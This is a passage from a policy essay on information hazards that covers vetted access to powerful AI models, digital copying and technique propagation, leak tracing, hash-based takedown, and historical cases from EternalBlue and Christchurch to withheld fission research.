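Limited circulation can be worthwhile even if the document will probably leak eventually. If scientists need five years to develop a treatment, the chance that one of the 50 people leaks the document before then is only about 22%. Publishing it immediately would give the scientists no head start. Even if the document does leak, an attack may not follow.

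When the members are organisations, the group often includes more people than the number of members suggests. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Bloomberg Government, June 2026) put the number of groups with access to Mythos at about 200. If each allowed 25 employees to use it, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in the first year, a leak that year would be almost certain.

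In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that outsiders in a private online forum had gained access to an early version of Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. Because the outsiders had access to the model but not a copy of it, the company still had a chance to shut them out.

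Vetted people can also turn to crime, which is worse because they already have skills that most outsiders lack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial, and a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, almost any vetting scheme would have admitted the attacker.

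### The power of gatekeepers

Whoever decides which people are trustworthy gains power over everyone else in the field. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A security firm with the strongest model may find flaws that its competitors can't. OpenAI was vetting users for a less restricted model of its own, and both companies were selling access as well as deciding who got it.

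Scientists can have similar conflicts of interest. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who had chaired the advisory board during the bird flu dispute, wrote a commentary after other laboratories had re-examined the botulinum toxin. Lewis and colleagues quote his view that it is unethical to "impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Researchers who withhold a sequence for safety also keep their rivals from working on it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or competition matters more to them.

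A gatekeeper may also leave out people who would check its work. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK's AI Security Institute had not taken part in testing the model before its release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

Government gatekeepers have problems too. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees decide which scientists may see people's genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, these committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block research the committee dislikes. The decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The NIH is also the world's largest funder of basic research, so it may not be objective about the risks of work it pays for.

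Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to create an independent board to write clear rules for pathogen data. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. These are good safeguards, but the company schemes have only some of them. Anthropic publishes target times for most decisions, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But it also judges the new applications itself, and it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

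### Researchers in poorer countries

Vetting rules can favour rich institutions even when wealth is not a criterion. For access to its biology programme, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a related scheme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but the scheme is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A small public laboratory may have excellent scientists and a need for help but no such agreement.

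Early access to Mythos was concentrated in a few countries. The first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The 150 organisations that joined in June were based in 15 countries. Hospitals and power companies elsewhere often run the same software and face the same attackers. They benefit if a partner finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, but they can't use the model to examine their own software.

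Secure research environments could widen the gap, because they are expensive to run and need a lot of computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They also think their rules can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts them. A platform paid for by Congress may do little for a laboratory in Lagos or Hanoi, and governments have less reason to adopt rules that shut out their own scientists.

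Countries that expect to be excluded from the vetted group may stop sharing virus samples, and then the vetted experts will know less about the virus too. Flu researchers had already seen a country that felt excluded do this. In 2007, Indonesia, one of the countries hit hardest by H5N1, was refusing to send samples to the WHO's network. It objected that foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments did not agree on new terms for sharing samples and vaccines until May 2011, a few months before Fouchier's talk in Malta. If the journals had then cut the details from the two flu papers, Indonesian health officials might have had to ask foreign gatekeepers for information about a virus that was killing people in their own country.

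## How digital copying and speed change the risk

Once a document leaks from a vetted group, the damage depends on how easily others can copy it. Müller argues that information technology has made such leaks worse, because people now duplicate and transport bits instead of atoms. Digital copies, he writes, are identical, unlimited in number, fast to move, and cheap and easy to make. He adds that they are hard to identify and trace, which matters mainly for recovering them. He thinks these properties create "a new quality of danger" for some kinds of information. One way to test this claim is to ask what people can do with a file that they couldn't already do with a printed manual and a photocopier.

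### Paper and files

A digital file is normally still identical to the original after ten rounds of copying, while a photocopy of a photocopy loses detail. If each generation lost 5% of the legible detail, the tenth would keep about 60%. Readers can usually guess a smudged word in ordinary prose, so the loss matters much more for long strings of data. Copying a file that contains a genetic sequence normally introduces no mistakes, but a typist who copies a 30,000-letter sequence from print and gets one letter in a thousand wrong will make about 30. Some of those mistakes might ruin the sequence, and nobody could spot them just by reading it over.

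A printing press also makes thousands of good copies, but it needs a publisher to pay for the paper, and a government can take that publisher to court, as the US government did with *The Progressive*. With a photocopier or a computer, any reader can make and distribute copies without a publisher.

Suppose everyone who receives an item passes it on to three people who don't have it yet. The first round adds 3 copies, the second adds 9, and the tenth adds 59,049. By then 88,573 people have it, including the person who started. Email makes a round a day easy, so this takes ten days. By post, at a round a week, it takes ten weeks, and the last recipients get a tenth-generation photocopy.

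Three copies each is a high estimate, especially on paper. If copying and posting the manual costs $10 a copy, each holder has to spend $30 and some time at a photocopier, and most people wouldn't bother. If the average falls from three copies to 0.8, the chain dies out after adding only four copies on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). So a modest fall in cost can have a very large effect if it lifts the average above one, because the chain then tends to keep growing until there are few new people left to reach.

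But files can spread without chains. Someone can put a file on a website, and every reader can download a perfect copy from there in a single round.

Speed matters most when the information will go out of date. If a software company needs 60 days to repair a flaw, there is time for only eight weekly rounds of copying, and 9,841 people have the details when the repair comes out. By email, the same number have them on the eighth day, with 52 days left to use them. A bomb manual doesn't go out of date like that, so someone who gets it in the tenth week can do about as much with it as someone who got it on the tenth day.

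People can also be slow to produce the material they send. In *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'*, a study of how al-Qaeda sympathisers used the Internet for training, Stenersen (2013) found that more than five years passed between fighters in Iraq starting to develop one homemade weapon and an instruction video for it reaching a jihadi forum. The fighters had the technology to do this sooner, and she thought they probably hadn't tried. By contrast, the US Department of Justice (1997) recounted testimony, based on a news article, that hours after the Oklahoma City bombing someone had posted directions for making the type of bomb used.

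### Finding the right page

Müller's list leaves out how much easier it has become to find information, though elsewhere in his paper he describes search engines as the main way people reach such sites. In 2002, the German national railway company asked Google, AltaVista and Yahoo to remove their links to the *Radikal* articles on sabotaging railway lines, and all three did. Removing a link leaves the page online, but far fewer people will come across it.

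Searching online at home takes seconds, but someone who wants a printed manual has to learn that it exists, find out which library or mail-order firm has it, and then request it, perhaps from a librarian who will remember them.

Easy copying also makes useful material harder to find in one way, because it leaves people with far more than they can use. *What Are the Roles of the Internet in Terrorism?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2015) mentions an offender who had 17,779 files of ideological material. Gill and colleagues suspected that many offenders had more than one person could properly read and understand. With a link or a recommendation, a reader knows which of these files to open. What Bostrom calls an attention hazard used to depend largely on an expert or a journalist pointing something out, but ranked search results can now do some of that for anybody.

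Readers can also ask for help online. In 1996, someone asked an Internet discussion group for an explosives recipe and got one the next day, according to the Justice Department. Stenersen thinks this kind of interaction is the main strength of jihadi forums. Dedicated people can find the technical material elsewhere, but the forums help less patient people who don't know where to start.

### Technique propagation

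A printed manual has no real equivalent of technique propagation, in which a program lets unskilled people use its author's method.

Schneier (1998), in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, explained the change in risk by comparing banknotes with electronic money. Forging banknotes takes skill, equipment and organisation, and even if a hundred people can do it, they won't affect the money supply. But if someone posts a program that cheats an electronic payment system, Schneier reckoned that a thousand people could have it in an hour and a hundred thousand in a week, which could bring down a currency. "Only the first attacker needs skill," he wrote, because everyone else can just run the software. He called this the speed of propagation, and later technique propagation.

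The later term, "technique propagation," comes from Schneier's book *Secrets and Lies*. *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies* (Udell, 2000), a review of the book, lists it as one of three factors that make online threats "qualitatively different" from older ones. The others are action at a distance, which lets a burglar in any country reach the same computer, and automation. In the newsletter, Schneier imagined a pickpocketing trick that works once in ten thousand tries. A thief on the street would starve, but online the same trick might succeed thirty times a day. That would take 300,000 attempts a day, which a program can easily make.

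Schneier's 2017 essay *Class Breaks* applies this to door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. But an attacker who finds a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may be able to make a card that opens every door, and if he publishes the software, anyone else can do the same. Schneier compared the change to moving from burglaries, which hit a few houses a year, to floods, which hit the whole town or nobody. The formula for the chance of at least one misuse doesn't measure how much harm a single misuse does.

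The same properties also help the people who repair flaws. Udell points out that one clever defender can find a fix and send it to everyone. He also reports that Schneier distinguished between documenting a flaw and distributing software that exploits it, and regarded the second as criminal. That distinction fits technique propagation well, because only the software lets people without the skill exploit the flaw.

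### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, EternalBlue showed how much damage a single leaked program could do. The US National Security Agency had developed it to attack Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a fix for the underlying flaw on 14 March. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, along with other tools taken from the agency.

Four weeks later, on 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, locked the owners' files and displayed a ransom demand. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. A security researcher stopped most of the spread, largely by accident, when he registered a web address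 that the program checked before it ran.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then used EternalBlue and other methods to spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. It also demanded payment, but paying gave victims no realistic way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

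The Shadow Brokers leaked a working program written by some of the NSA's best programmers, and the people behind each attack used it. If the leak had been only a printed description of the flaw, the attackers would have had to write one themselves.

But the attackers weren't amateurs. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Both states employ capable programmers who might have managed without the leak, particularly since Microsoft's repair gave them a clue about where to look, so the leak may only have saved them time. Less sophisticated criminals also used EternalBlue, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and they are better examples of what Schneier had in mind.

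The WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, and the NotPetya attack began 105 days after the release. The patch could also be copied perfectly, and it was free for the versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported. But it protected only the computers whose owners installed it, while each attacker needed just one copy of EternalBlue. NotPetya could spread even to patched computers by stealing passwords from unpatched ones on the same network.

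### What was already in the library

Sceptics have a good reply when the information is a set of instructions rather than a program, because much of that information was in print before most people had heard of the Internet.

For the Justice Department's 1997 report, a committee checked how easily the public could get bomb-making information. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, which any visitor could read and copy. The FBI's explosives unit had another 48 "underground" titles, all easy to buy. Other useful books had been published for soldiers, farmers or road builders. The committee then found more than 110 texts on a single website.

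By that count, the Internet had mostly added another place to find information people could already get. The department also reported that bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. Very few Americans were online for most of that decade, so the Internet can't explain much of the rise.

The department expected bomb-making instructions to keep playing "a significant role" in terrorism, and it supported what became the federal law against giving them to would-be criminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) credits the department's report with helping to pass that law, which First Amendment concerns had held up in Congress.

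A page on the Internet also reaches many people who would never have made much effort to find the same information in a library. In August 1996, two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, burned themselves badly when a mixture they had read about online caught fire on a kitchen stove. They probably wouldn't have tracked down the recipe in a specialist collection. Most of the readers the Internet adds are probably less determined than the people who used to send away for manuals, and so less likely to carry out an attack, but there are far more of them.

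### What attackers learn online

Gill and colleagues studied how the Internet was used by 227 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the UK, or had died committing it there, since 1990. Of these, 54% had used it to learn about some aspect of what they were planning, rising to 76% from 2012 onwards. About a third had used online resources to prepare for an attack, but only one in ten had used them to get past an obstacle in the physical planning.

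That last figure comes closest to measuring whether online instructions made a difference, but it is probably too low because the researchers worked mainly from press reports, which often omit what a person read or how it helped. They also found that terrorism arrests hadn't surged as Internet use grew, and that arrests followed new laws more closely. They concluded that the Internet had to some extent replaced other ways of learning rather than created more terrorists.

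*The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, a study of 231 people who acted between 2012 and 2019, found that 84% had learned about or planned their activity online. This figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes watching propaganda and booking flights, and about half the sample had travelled or tried to travel to join the group. Roughly nine in ten American adults used the Internet anyway. About 7% of the sample had used it to overcome an obstacle, and the study's example is a lack of money.

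There is even some evidence that attackers who rely on the Internet do worse. Gill and colleagues describe an earlier study, by two of them, of terrorists who acted alone. Those who had used online tools to prepare were significantly less likely to kill or injure anyone, although they more often chose poorly defended targets. The American study also concluded that using the Internet may reduce attackers' chances of success.

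One possible reason is that people who prepare online are easier to catch. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) examined 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales. Among the attackers, those who had adopted their views mainly online were the most likely to have their plots foiled. The study examined how they came to hold their views, not whether they followed online instructions. CREST's *Exploring the role of the internet in the radicalisation process*, a summary of related research, suggests that the traces people leave online may alert the authorities to them.

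But weaker attackers may also be more likely to go online. *Terrorist use of the internet by the numbers*, the journal version of the British study, found that people acting alone needed more online learning because they had no group to learn from. If they failed more often, it might be because they lacked a group, and they might have done even worse without the online instructions. These studies can't separate the two explanations. They also depend heavily on people who got caught, so they may miss attackers who read the same material and hid it well.

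Stenersen followed a beginners' explosives course that ran on a jihadi forum in April and May 2011, and found that few readers visibly took part. By that November, the discussion had been viewed more than 19,000 times, but only 58 members had posted in it during the course, nine of them regularly, and six had taken the test at the end of the first part. The course collapsed after about a month when the instructor's assistant, who had been running it, disappeared. Silent readers may still have learned something, and one capable reader would be enough for an attack.

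### A change of degree or of kind

For written instructions, the change is one of degree. More people can get a bomb manual, sooner, more cheaply and without asking anyone. They still need the materials, skill and nerve to use it, as they did when manuals came by post. Most attackers now use the Internet, as most people do, but few seem to have depended on it to get past a practical problem. A large enough change of degree could still be serious if the instructions were easy to follow and a single success could kill thousands of people, but we can learn little about that case from bomb manuals.

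Müller is right that working attack programs pose a new kind of danger, one that better photocopiers would not have created. A person who copies such a program gets most of the ability to carry out the attack, and can use it on many computers at once.

The Internet is only partly responsible for this. Floppy disks were already spreading viruses and other working programs in the 1980s. Computers made it possible to package a skill in a program, and the Internet then made it easy for attackers to get the program and to reach their targets with it. Müller groups bombs, poisons and hacking tools under "technique propagation", but only the hacking tools fully fit that description.

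This affects what is worth restricting. Taking a manual off one website achieves little if 50 similar books are in a public library. Keeping an attack program private can achieve much more, because many people who could run it couldn't write it, and each week of delay gives more computer owners time to fix the flaw it exploits.

Genetic sequences and design files fall in between. Exact copying matters for them, as the typist's 30 mistakes show, and someone can send a file straight to a supplier without understanding it. But turning a sequence into a virus still takes laboratory work. The more of that work a company or machine will do for the sender, the closer the file comes to being a working tool.

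## Whether digital copies can be traced or recalled

Müller also wrote that digital copies are "hard to identify and to trace". Whether he was right depends on what someone is trying to find out. After a leak, a file's owner may want to know who leaked it, who has received it, or where every copy is now.

### Finding who leaked it

The usual way to trace a leaked copy is to give each recipient a slightly different one. One copy of a report might have "about forty" where another has "some forty", or one copy of a picture might be slightly darker in a corner. If a copy turns up in public, the owner checks whose it was. This works on paper too, but a typist has to prepare every version, whereas a computer can produce a million different copies almost as easily as one.

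Each place in the file with two possible versions doubles the number of different copies, so three places give 8 copies. Twenty places give 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is enough for everyone in a city of a million people to have a different copy.

The owner can use a mark to identify which copy leaked, but not who leaked it, because someone may have stolen the copy from an honest recipient. The mark is also useless if the owner never sees the leaked copy, for example because the leaker gave it privately to one attacker. Anyone can remove the mark by restating the contents in their own words. This is easy with a bomb recipe but much harder with a long genetic sequence.

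People may still be more careful if they know their copies are marked. In the earlier example of 50 people with a dangerous document, the chance of a leak over ten years was about 39%. If that extra care halved each person's chance of leaking the document, the figure would fall to about 22%.

#### When recipients work together

Recipients can defeat a simple scheme by comparing their copies. Each place where two copies differ is a mark, and the recipients can use either version of it in a new copy. Suppose there are four marks, and Ann's copy has the pattern 0011 while Ben's has 0101. The copies differ in the two middle places, so Ann and Ben can produce 0001 or 0111, either of which might match an innocent recipient's copy.

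If each copy has 20 marks and every pattern is in use, the copies of two people picked at random differ in about 10 places. By mixing their copies at 10 such places, the two can make 1,024 versions, of which 1,022 match other people's copies. So the owner may well accuse an innocent person.

*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) presents schemes for tracing leaks among a large number of authorised recipients. A pay-television subscriber, for example, has a decoder containing secret keys and might copy those keys for other people. In a simplified version, each subscriber gets one key at random from each of 100 groups of 50 keys, and a pirate decoder also needs a key from every group. If five subscribers pool their keys to build one, at least one of them must have supplied 20 or more of its 100 keys. An innocent subscriber would have only about two keys in common with it by chance,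 so the subscriber with the most matches is almost certainly guilty.

This method traces the decoder but not the film, which a subscriber can unlock, record and share. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* describes a second layer of protection, a hidden watermark in the picture that identifies the customer. The watermark needs a code that still works when several customers combine their copies.

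Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed such codes in the 1990s. Their basic idea is easiest to see with four recipients and 300 marks, each of which has a version A and a version B:

| Recipient | First 100 marks | Second 100 marks | Third 100 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A |

The owner scatters the marks through the file in a secret order, so no recipient knows which group a mark belongs to. Only recipient 2 has different versions in the first and second groups. If recipient 2 isn't involved in the leak, the others can't tell those two groups apart, and the leaked copy will contain about the same share of Bs in both. A large difference therefore suggests that recipient 2 was involved. Similar comparisons can identify other recipients who took part.

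But this takes a lot of marks. Two would be enough to tell four people's copies apart if nobody colluded, but this example uses 300. If any number of recipients might collude, the length of Boneh and Shaw's basic code grows roughly with the cube of the number of recipients, so ten times as many people need about a thousand times as many marks. Later codes are shorter, but they still need more marks to resist larger groups of colluders. A two-page set of instructions probably doesn't have room for them, though a two-hour film does.

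### Finding who received it

Someone who downloads a bomb manual usually leaves several records, while someone who buys one with cash leaves almost none. The website's server normally logs the time, the file and the network address of the reader's connection, and the Internet provider may be able to match that address to a customer. If the reader has signed in, the website also has an account name. The reader's computer may keep a history of the visit.

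For an ordinary reader, Müller seems to have had it backwards when he wrote that downloading gives people "relative anonymity". But a reader who takes some trouble can hide quite well. Everyone in a household or café may share one network address. A virtual private network (VPN) shows the website the VPN company's address instead of the reader's. Tor, a free anonymity network, passes the connection through several volunteers' computers, so that no single computer can reveal both who is reading and what they are reading. With end-to-end encryption, a messaging company can deliver a file without being able to see what it is, although the company may still know who sent it to whom. No server records a memory stick passed from one person to another.

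Logs therefore miss many of the people who most want to stay hidden. If 1,000 people download a weapon design and 50 of them conceal who they are, investigators might identify most of the other 950, but a person planning an attack has more reason than most to be among the 50. Still, many attackers are careless, and the studies of convicted extremists suggested that the traces people leave online may help the authorities catch them.

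Most of the names in a log of readers will belong to harmless people. If one reader in a million would carry out an attack, a list of 10,000 names would probably not include a single attacker. The list could help police narrow down suspects after an attack, but until then it is mainly a record of what students, journalists and curious people have been reading, which is a serious intrusion on their privacy.

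Access logs are much more useful when readers never get a copy, as in the secure research environments proposed for virus data. Once somebody has downloaded a file, the owner's log won't show who they pass it to.

### Finding copies by their fingerprints

Computers usually find copies of a file by comparing *hashes*, which are short strings of characters calculated from each file. Identical files always have the same *exact hash*, but changing a single letter in a file gives it a completely different one. A website can quickly check each new upload against a list of millions of hashes.

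Several companies can also share a list of hashes without sharing the material itself. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT, 2026) runs a shared hash database for technology companies and notes that nobody can reconstruct the content from the hashes. A list of hashes of hazardous papers would therefore tell attackers very little, which would reduce the risk Esvelt feared, that a list of the papers themselves would show attackers where to look.

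An exact hash no longer matches once someone crops a picture or saves it at a lower quality. A *perceptual hash* is meant to stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Two pictures might count as a match if no more than five of the 64 digits differ.

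A looser limit for matching pictures catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures. If a service checks 100 million uploads a day and wrongly matches one in a million, it will flag 100 of them by mistake. Unless someone reviews those matches, the service will delete harmless material.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The company's lawyer Sonderby (2019) reported in *Update on New Zealand* that the video was viewed fewer than 200 times during the broadcast and about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it. Nobody reported it to the company until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

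Facebook made a hash of the original video and used it to look for copies. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload, about 80% of those it found, and removed about 300,000 more that had already appeared. Nobody knows how many copies it didn't find, or how many people had saved the video on their own computers.

In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Facebook executive Rosen (2019) explained why matching had missed so many copies of the video. The company found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some users kept editing the video to get past Facebook's systems, but many others altered it unintentionally, for instance by filming a television or computer screen with their phones. Some websites also cut the video into new formats. Facebook began matching the soundtrack as well, because it was sometimes unchanged when the picture was too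 different to recognise.

The company had more success tracing where the copies came from. Rosen mentions that many of them showed the bookmarks toolbar of the person who had recorded their screen, and that it matched the toolbar in the copy posted to 8chan. The toolbar served as an accidental mark that suggested where much of the later spread had started, but it didn't allow the company to recall any copies.

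Years after the Christchurch attack, companies were still looking for material from it. At the end of 2025, 90,772 of the roughly 2.4 million hashes in GIFCT's database carried the Christchurch label. This is not a count of versions, since one version can have several hashes and the label can cover other material the attacker produced.

Dangerous technical information might be easier to contain than the Christchurch video in one respect. Few people would want to share a virus's genetic sequence for its own sake, so there would probably be fewer altered copies to find. Rosen contrasts the video with official Islamic State propaganda, which goes to a hard core of followers and which mainstream broadcasters do not repeat. But the people who did want the sequence would include those who worry us most, and they could exchange it privately.

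### Matching and takedown in 2025 and 2026

Hash matching has become more common since Christchurch. GIFCT had 39 member platforms at the end of 2025, up from 33 a year earlier, although X, one of its founding members, left during the year. The database gained about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items was still about 408,000, the same as at the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). Much of the growth may therefore have come from new versions of old material. Each company decides what to do about a match, so nothing is removed automatically.

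Only about 200 of those 408,000 items are texts, and the rest are images and videos. That is a serious limitation for dangerous information, much of which is written down. A translated or paraphrased bomb manual works just as well as the original, but neither an exact hash nor a picture hash will match it. The software that screens DNA orders had a similar problem with the redesigned proteins.

Governments have recently begun to require faster removal of intimate pictures shared without consent. These pictures are a good test of recall because hardly anyone defends their spread, though they differ from dangerous information in that the person in them has a right over them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a picture after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this in May 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's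 *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", as the National Law Review explains. The altered copies of the Christchurch attack video suggest that this requirement will miss many copies.

The British regulator Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until 30 September to use hash matching against such pictures or show that another method worked equally well. Platforms that do neither can be fined up to 10% of global revenue. People can create the hash on their own phone or computer, so they never have to hand over the picture.

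Compliance has been mixed so far. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reported in October that the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several services had started adopting a matching system, while several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead. Blocking leaves the pictures online, where people in other countries can still copy them.

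Copies that remain in private hands are also hard to count. The broadcaster RTÉ reported that Ireland's hotline confirmed 459 cases of people sharing intimate images in 2025. The images were publicly accessible in 456 of those cases, and only three involved encrypted or private channels. These figures probably reflect what people come across and report rather than where most of the images are.

### The disc key of 2007

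Attempts at recall can also make things worse. In 2007 this happened with a secret number, a key to the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs that could, with a suitable program, unlock most of the discs then on sale. Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) explains that a few websites had carried the key for months before AACS LA, which oversees the protection, began sending letters demanding its removal. Thousands of people responded by posting it themselves.

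One of the letters went to Digg, a website where users voted on links to news stories. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* reports that Digg started deleting entries that led to the key, but users added new ones faster than staff could remove them, and for a while every item on the front page was about the key. That night Digg gave up, and its founder posted the key himself. A student project hosted by Stanford (2007) found that the number of Google results for the key rose from 9,410 to more than 700,000 within a week. These figures count pages rather than people, but the letters had clearly backfired.

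The key was only 16 bytes long. Princeton CITP pointed out that the film industry had no hope of stopping people from sharing it, because it had failed to stop them from sharing films of more than a gigabyte, over 60 million times as large. People put the key on T-shirts and in songs, and one designer turned it into the colours of a flag. No system for matching files could have caught all these versions. A copy stayed in the Linux operating system's source code until 2024.

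AACS LA also switched to a different key for new discs, but hackers reportedly had the new key about a week before the first of those discs reached the shops.

Recalling dangerous information is probably less difficult than the case suggests. Many people posted the key to protest against the idea that a company could forbid a number, and they did not expect anyone to die as a result. A request to take down instructions for making a lethal virus would meet much less resistance. The German railway company in Müller's example had some success with the *Radikal* articles on sabotage. It sued one Dutch provider that refused to stop hosting them and another that refused to remove links to further copies, and it won both cases. But a court can only give orders to hosts that somebody has found, and it has little power over those abroad.

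### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose 10 people have a file, the owner asks them all to delete it, and each is 99% likely to do so completely. If their chances are independent, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the 10th power, or about 90%. With 100 people it is about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. For a 90% chance with 1,000 people, each would have to be about 99.99% likely to delete the file completely.

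A 99% chance that each person deletes a file is optimistic, because people often have copies they have forgotten about. An email attachment may also be on a phone and in a backup. If 10 people each have one copy and a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance of a complete recall is 90%. If each person has three copies and the same chance of deleting each one, it falls to 74%.

Recall is much easier when one company controls every copy. In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to sell them. A bookshop could not have taken back paperbacks this way. Similarly, a company can shut down an AI model that it hosts, but not copies that people have downloaded.

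An incomplete recall may still do some good. If each of 1,000 people is 99% likely to delete a file, an average of 10 will still have it. However, those 10 are unlikely to be a random sample. Some may have kept the file because they want to use it, and any of them could post it again.

Müller was therefore right that digital technology has made it harder to recover every copy, except where one company controls them all. It has also made leakers easier to find if the owner marked the copies beforehand, and most readers easier to identify, though not those who take care to hide. But even if the police arrest the leaker or visit everyone in a server's log, people who have read the information will still know it.

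## Whether withholding works when others can make the same discovery

Controls on copies don't stop a person from working out the same information independently, as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb, because there is no leaker to trace and no copy to recall. Withholding a discovery can still help, though some people consider it pointless because someone else will soon make the same one. Rediscovery has taken anywhere from a few weeks to 16 years, and even a short delay can be useful if people spend it preparing.

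### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process now called fission. They published it in January. The next question was whether each split atom releases enough new neutrons to split others. If it did, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was working in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep results about them out of the journals and share them privately among laboratories in friendly countries. Szilard and his colleagues later sent their own papers to a journal but asked it to delay printing them, to keep the credit for being first.

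Joliot's team found the extra neutrons and published in March. At the end of the month, Szilard's circle cabled Paris to ask for restraint. Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already told the press about related work. The New York physicists then let their own papers appear. In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. By the end of that month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium.

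One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But even if Joliot had kept silent, it might not have achieved much, because two groups in New York found the same neutrons within weeks of his team, using fairly ordinary equipment, and German physicists could have done so too.

The Americans tried again in 1940, when more of them feared Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on uranium, and authors agreed to hold back any that the committee thought sensitive. This voluntary system worked well enough that a 1941 paper reporting the discovery of plutonium was not published until 1946.

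Withholding a paper did not always stop the other side from reaching the same idea. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper arguing that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element that might fuel a bomb. By mid-July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had put much the same idea in a report for the German army.

Withholding a measurement may have done more good. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a result showing that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. When Walther Bothe measured graphite in Germany in 1941, he got a discouraging figure, apparently because his sample was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. The episode shows that a rival who repeats an experiment can get it wrong. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, since another German physicist suspected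 the impurities and the army also had to consider the cost of purifying graphite.

Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter may not have been decisive.

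### Public-key cryptography, found twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. *Public-key cryptography* removed that need by letting anyone encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published. Only the recipient has the matching private key that decrypts the message. Websites and banks now depend on public-key cryptography.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, found the main ideas first and kept them secret. Academics in the United States then found them without knowing about the British work:

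| Idea | Secret discovery at GCHQ | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages don't require a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
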